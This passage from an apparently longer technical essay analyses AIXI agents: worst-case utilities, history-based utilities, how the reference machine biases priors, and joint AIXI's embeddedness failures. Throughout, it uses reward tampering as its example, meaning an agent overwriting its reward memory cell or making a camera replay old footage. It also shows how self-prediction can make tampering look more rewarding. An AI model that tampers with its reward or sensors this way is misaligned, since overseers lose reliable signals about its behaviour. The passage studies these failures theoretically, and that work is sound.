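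The worst-case rule has an advantage in computability. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce rising estimates that approach it, even if no one can tell how close the latest estimate is. Running a model for longer can reveal more of its output. If rewards are non-negative and missing output is worth 0, each newly discovered output can only raise the estimate of a policy's value. If rewards are negative, each discovery can lower the estimate, and in general the value is no longer lower semicomputable. The worst-case rule assigns the lowest possible utility to any output not yet found, so its estimates only rise. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this works for any continuous, non-negative utility that is itself lower semicomputable.

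The result does not directly make AIXI easier to approximate, since near-optimal versions of AIXI were already limit-computable, though the exactly optimal agent may be harder to compute. *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth's forum summary, describes the work as an early conference paper without complete proofs.

### Whether a utility on histories can express a feature

A designer cannot use such a utility to make the agent care about the key directly, because a history contains only actions and observations. Two states of the world that produced the same history must receive the same utility, even if the operator pressed 1 in one and 0 in the other. Alex Mennen raised a similar objection in the forum post *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012), pointing out that an agent which optimises its inputs cannot optimise aspects of the world it never observes.

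If the observations include a video of the key, the utility can count the frames that show a finger on the 1. The agent then gains nothing by outputting the string that overwrites the memory cell, but it would gain a great deal by outputting a string that made the camera replay old footage. Since the agent's own actions are part of the history, designers could give a utility of 0 to any history that contains such a string, but they would have to know the string in advance.

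A utility on histories can express the expected value of a feature $F$ given the history, much as expected reward could stand in for the unseen reward when the agent guessed a hidden bit. But AIXI's mixture cannot supply the probabilities needed to compute this expectation, because its programs print observations and rewards but not $F$. Someone has to specify how histories relate to $F$, and the definition of modelling a feature was meant to address this problem.

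With instrumental rewards, Kosoy's robot bodyguard could not prefer one form of its own destruction to another. A utility on finite histories allows this preference, because it can be high for a history that ends as the robot steps in front of a bullet and low for one that ends as it walks off a roof. The utility still can't depend on whether the person it was guarding survived, except through how likely the history makes survival.

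### How the reference machine affects rival hypotheses

AIXI's prior favours models with short programs, but the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the universal machine that runs it.

Suppose that on a machine $U$, the shortest program for the key model has 1,000 bits and the shortest for the cell model has 1,010. The prior odds are then about a thousand to one in favour of the key. Now define a machine $U'$ on which the one-bit program 1 runs the cell model, and any program that begins with 0 runs the rest of its bits on $U$. On $U'$ the cell model needs 1 bit and the key model needs 1,001, so the odds are $2^{1000}$ to one in favour of the cell.

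Every other program has become only one bit longer. This hardly matters for pure prediction. Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains that a universal predictor makes a limited number of errors on any computable sequence of bits, and that changing the machine changes this number by at most a constant. AIXI has no such guarantee, because its beliefs affect what it tries and therefore what it learns.

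An agent that starts out nearly certain of the cell model sends the peculiar string at once. If reward actually follows the key, the agent receives 0 and corrects its mistake, provided it survives the experiment. An agent that starts out nearly certain of the key model never sends the string, so it never finds out whether it is wrong.

Leike and Hutter use a lasting bias of this kind to build their "dogmatic" priors, which make AIXI follow almost any chosen policy. They add a model that copies the original mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after any deviation. While the agent follows the policy, the copy and the original predict equally well, so the copy keeps its weight of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, or about 0.91 when $\varepsilon=0.1$. If values lie between 0 and 1, a deviation is worth at most 0.091, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects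 more than 0.1 from it.

This takes surprisingly little distortion, since at $\varepsilon=0.1$ the dogmatic machine can run any program for the original machine with about 4 extra bits. Designers might require their machine and a standard one to imitate each other with short programs, but they would still have to choose the standard. Leike and Hutter also describe an attempt to find a natural machine by letting universal machines simulate one another at random and looking for a stable distribution over them, but no such distribution exists.

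AIXI's optimality does not settle the choice either. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal because no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged over environments with AIXI's own prior. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on one machine can score close to the minimum when the average uses another machine's prior. A designer could choose a machine that favours the key, but building it the way $U'$ was built would require a working program for the key model.

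### When the agent's own computer is part of the world

AIXI can model the memory cell that stores its reward, because the cell can be part of its environment, but it cannot represent an event that overwrites its own program. It plans as if its policy will keep choosing the actions whatever happens, so it would misjudge a string that overwrote the program the way the peculiar string overwrites the number in the cell.

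In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a direct remedy that others had usually assumed, without proof, would fail. Their agent, joint AIXI, uses the universal prior to predict the entire sequence of actions, observations and rewards, so it treats its own actions as products of the same laws as everything else.

A joint model also gains or loses weight according to how well it predicted the agent's actions, whereas for an ordinary Bayesian learner the policy's factors cancel in Bayes' rule. Suppose that the key and cell models have equal weight, and that the cell model gives the peculiar string a probability of 0.5 while the key model gives it 0.1. Each ordinary answer then multiplies the odds of the cell model by 0.5/0.9, so ten of them reduce the odds to about 1 to 357, and the agent's own ordinary answers count as evidence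 that reward follows the key.

The same effect can encourage tampering. If the agent considers sending the string before it has sent any answers, that action favours the cell model by five to one. The string's expected reward is 5/6, compared with 0.7 for an ordinary answer. An ordinary Bayesian learner with the same weights would expect a reward of only 0.5 from the string.

Joint AIXI's predictions of its own actions may also be poor. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so the class may contain no model that describes its actions correctly. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. They use one of the simplest possible environments, which returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's mixture never learns this rule reliably, although AIXI's usual mixture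 does.

Normalising the joint mixture repairs the failure for every deterministic environment in the class. This implies that the original mixture's probability for the right reward stays too low because some of the probability goes missing, not because the mixture comes to favour the wrong reward. If missing output meant death, joint AIXI would keep expecting to die on these sequences, however long it survived. Whether normalisation also works for stochastic environments is an open problem. The proof of failure is also limited, since joint AIXI might never choose the action sequences that cause the failure.

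The reverse problem arises when the environment contains another agent like AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that such an environment may be too hard to compute to belong to AIXI's model class. In that case, guarantees that assume the class contains the true environment no longer apply.

One solution adds a reflective oracle to the machines in the class. The oracle answers questions about what these machines will output, even when they consult the oracle themselves. This puts the agent and its environments on the same level of computability. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, but the agent still has unlimited computing power, so they find it unclear how it would treat improvements to its own hardware. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) goes further and describes an agent that its environment computes and can modify.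 In the most extreme version, the agent is a set of bits on the environment's tape. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions can explain much about intelligence.

For an agent of that kind, the definition of modelling a feature has much the same problem as it does when a message leads the operator to smash the computer. If some string would overwrite the agent's program, the agent no longer chooses what the computer does afterwards, and we would have to imagine someone outside the world supplying the remaining actions.
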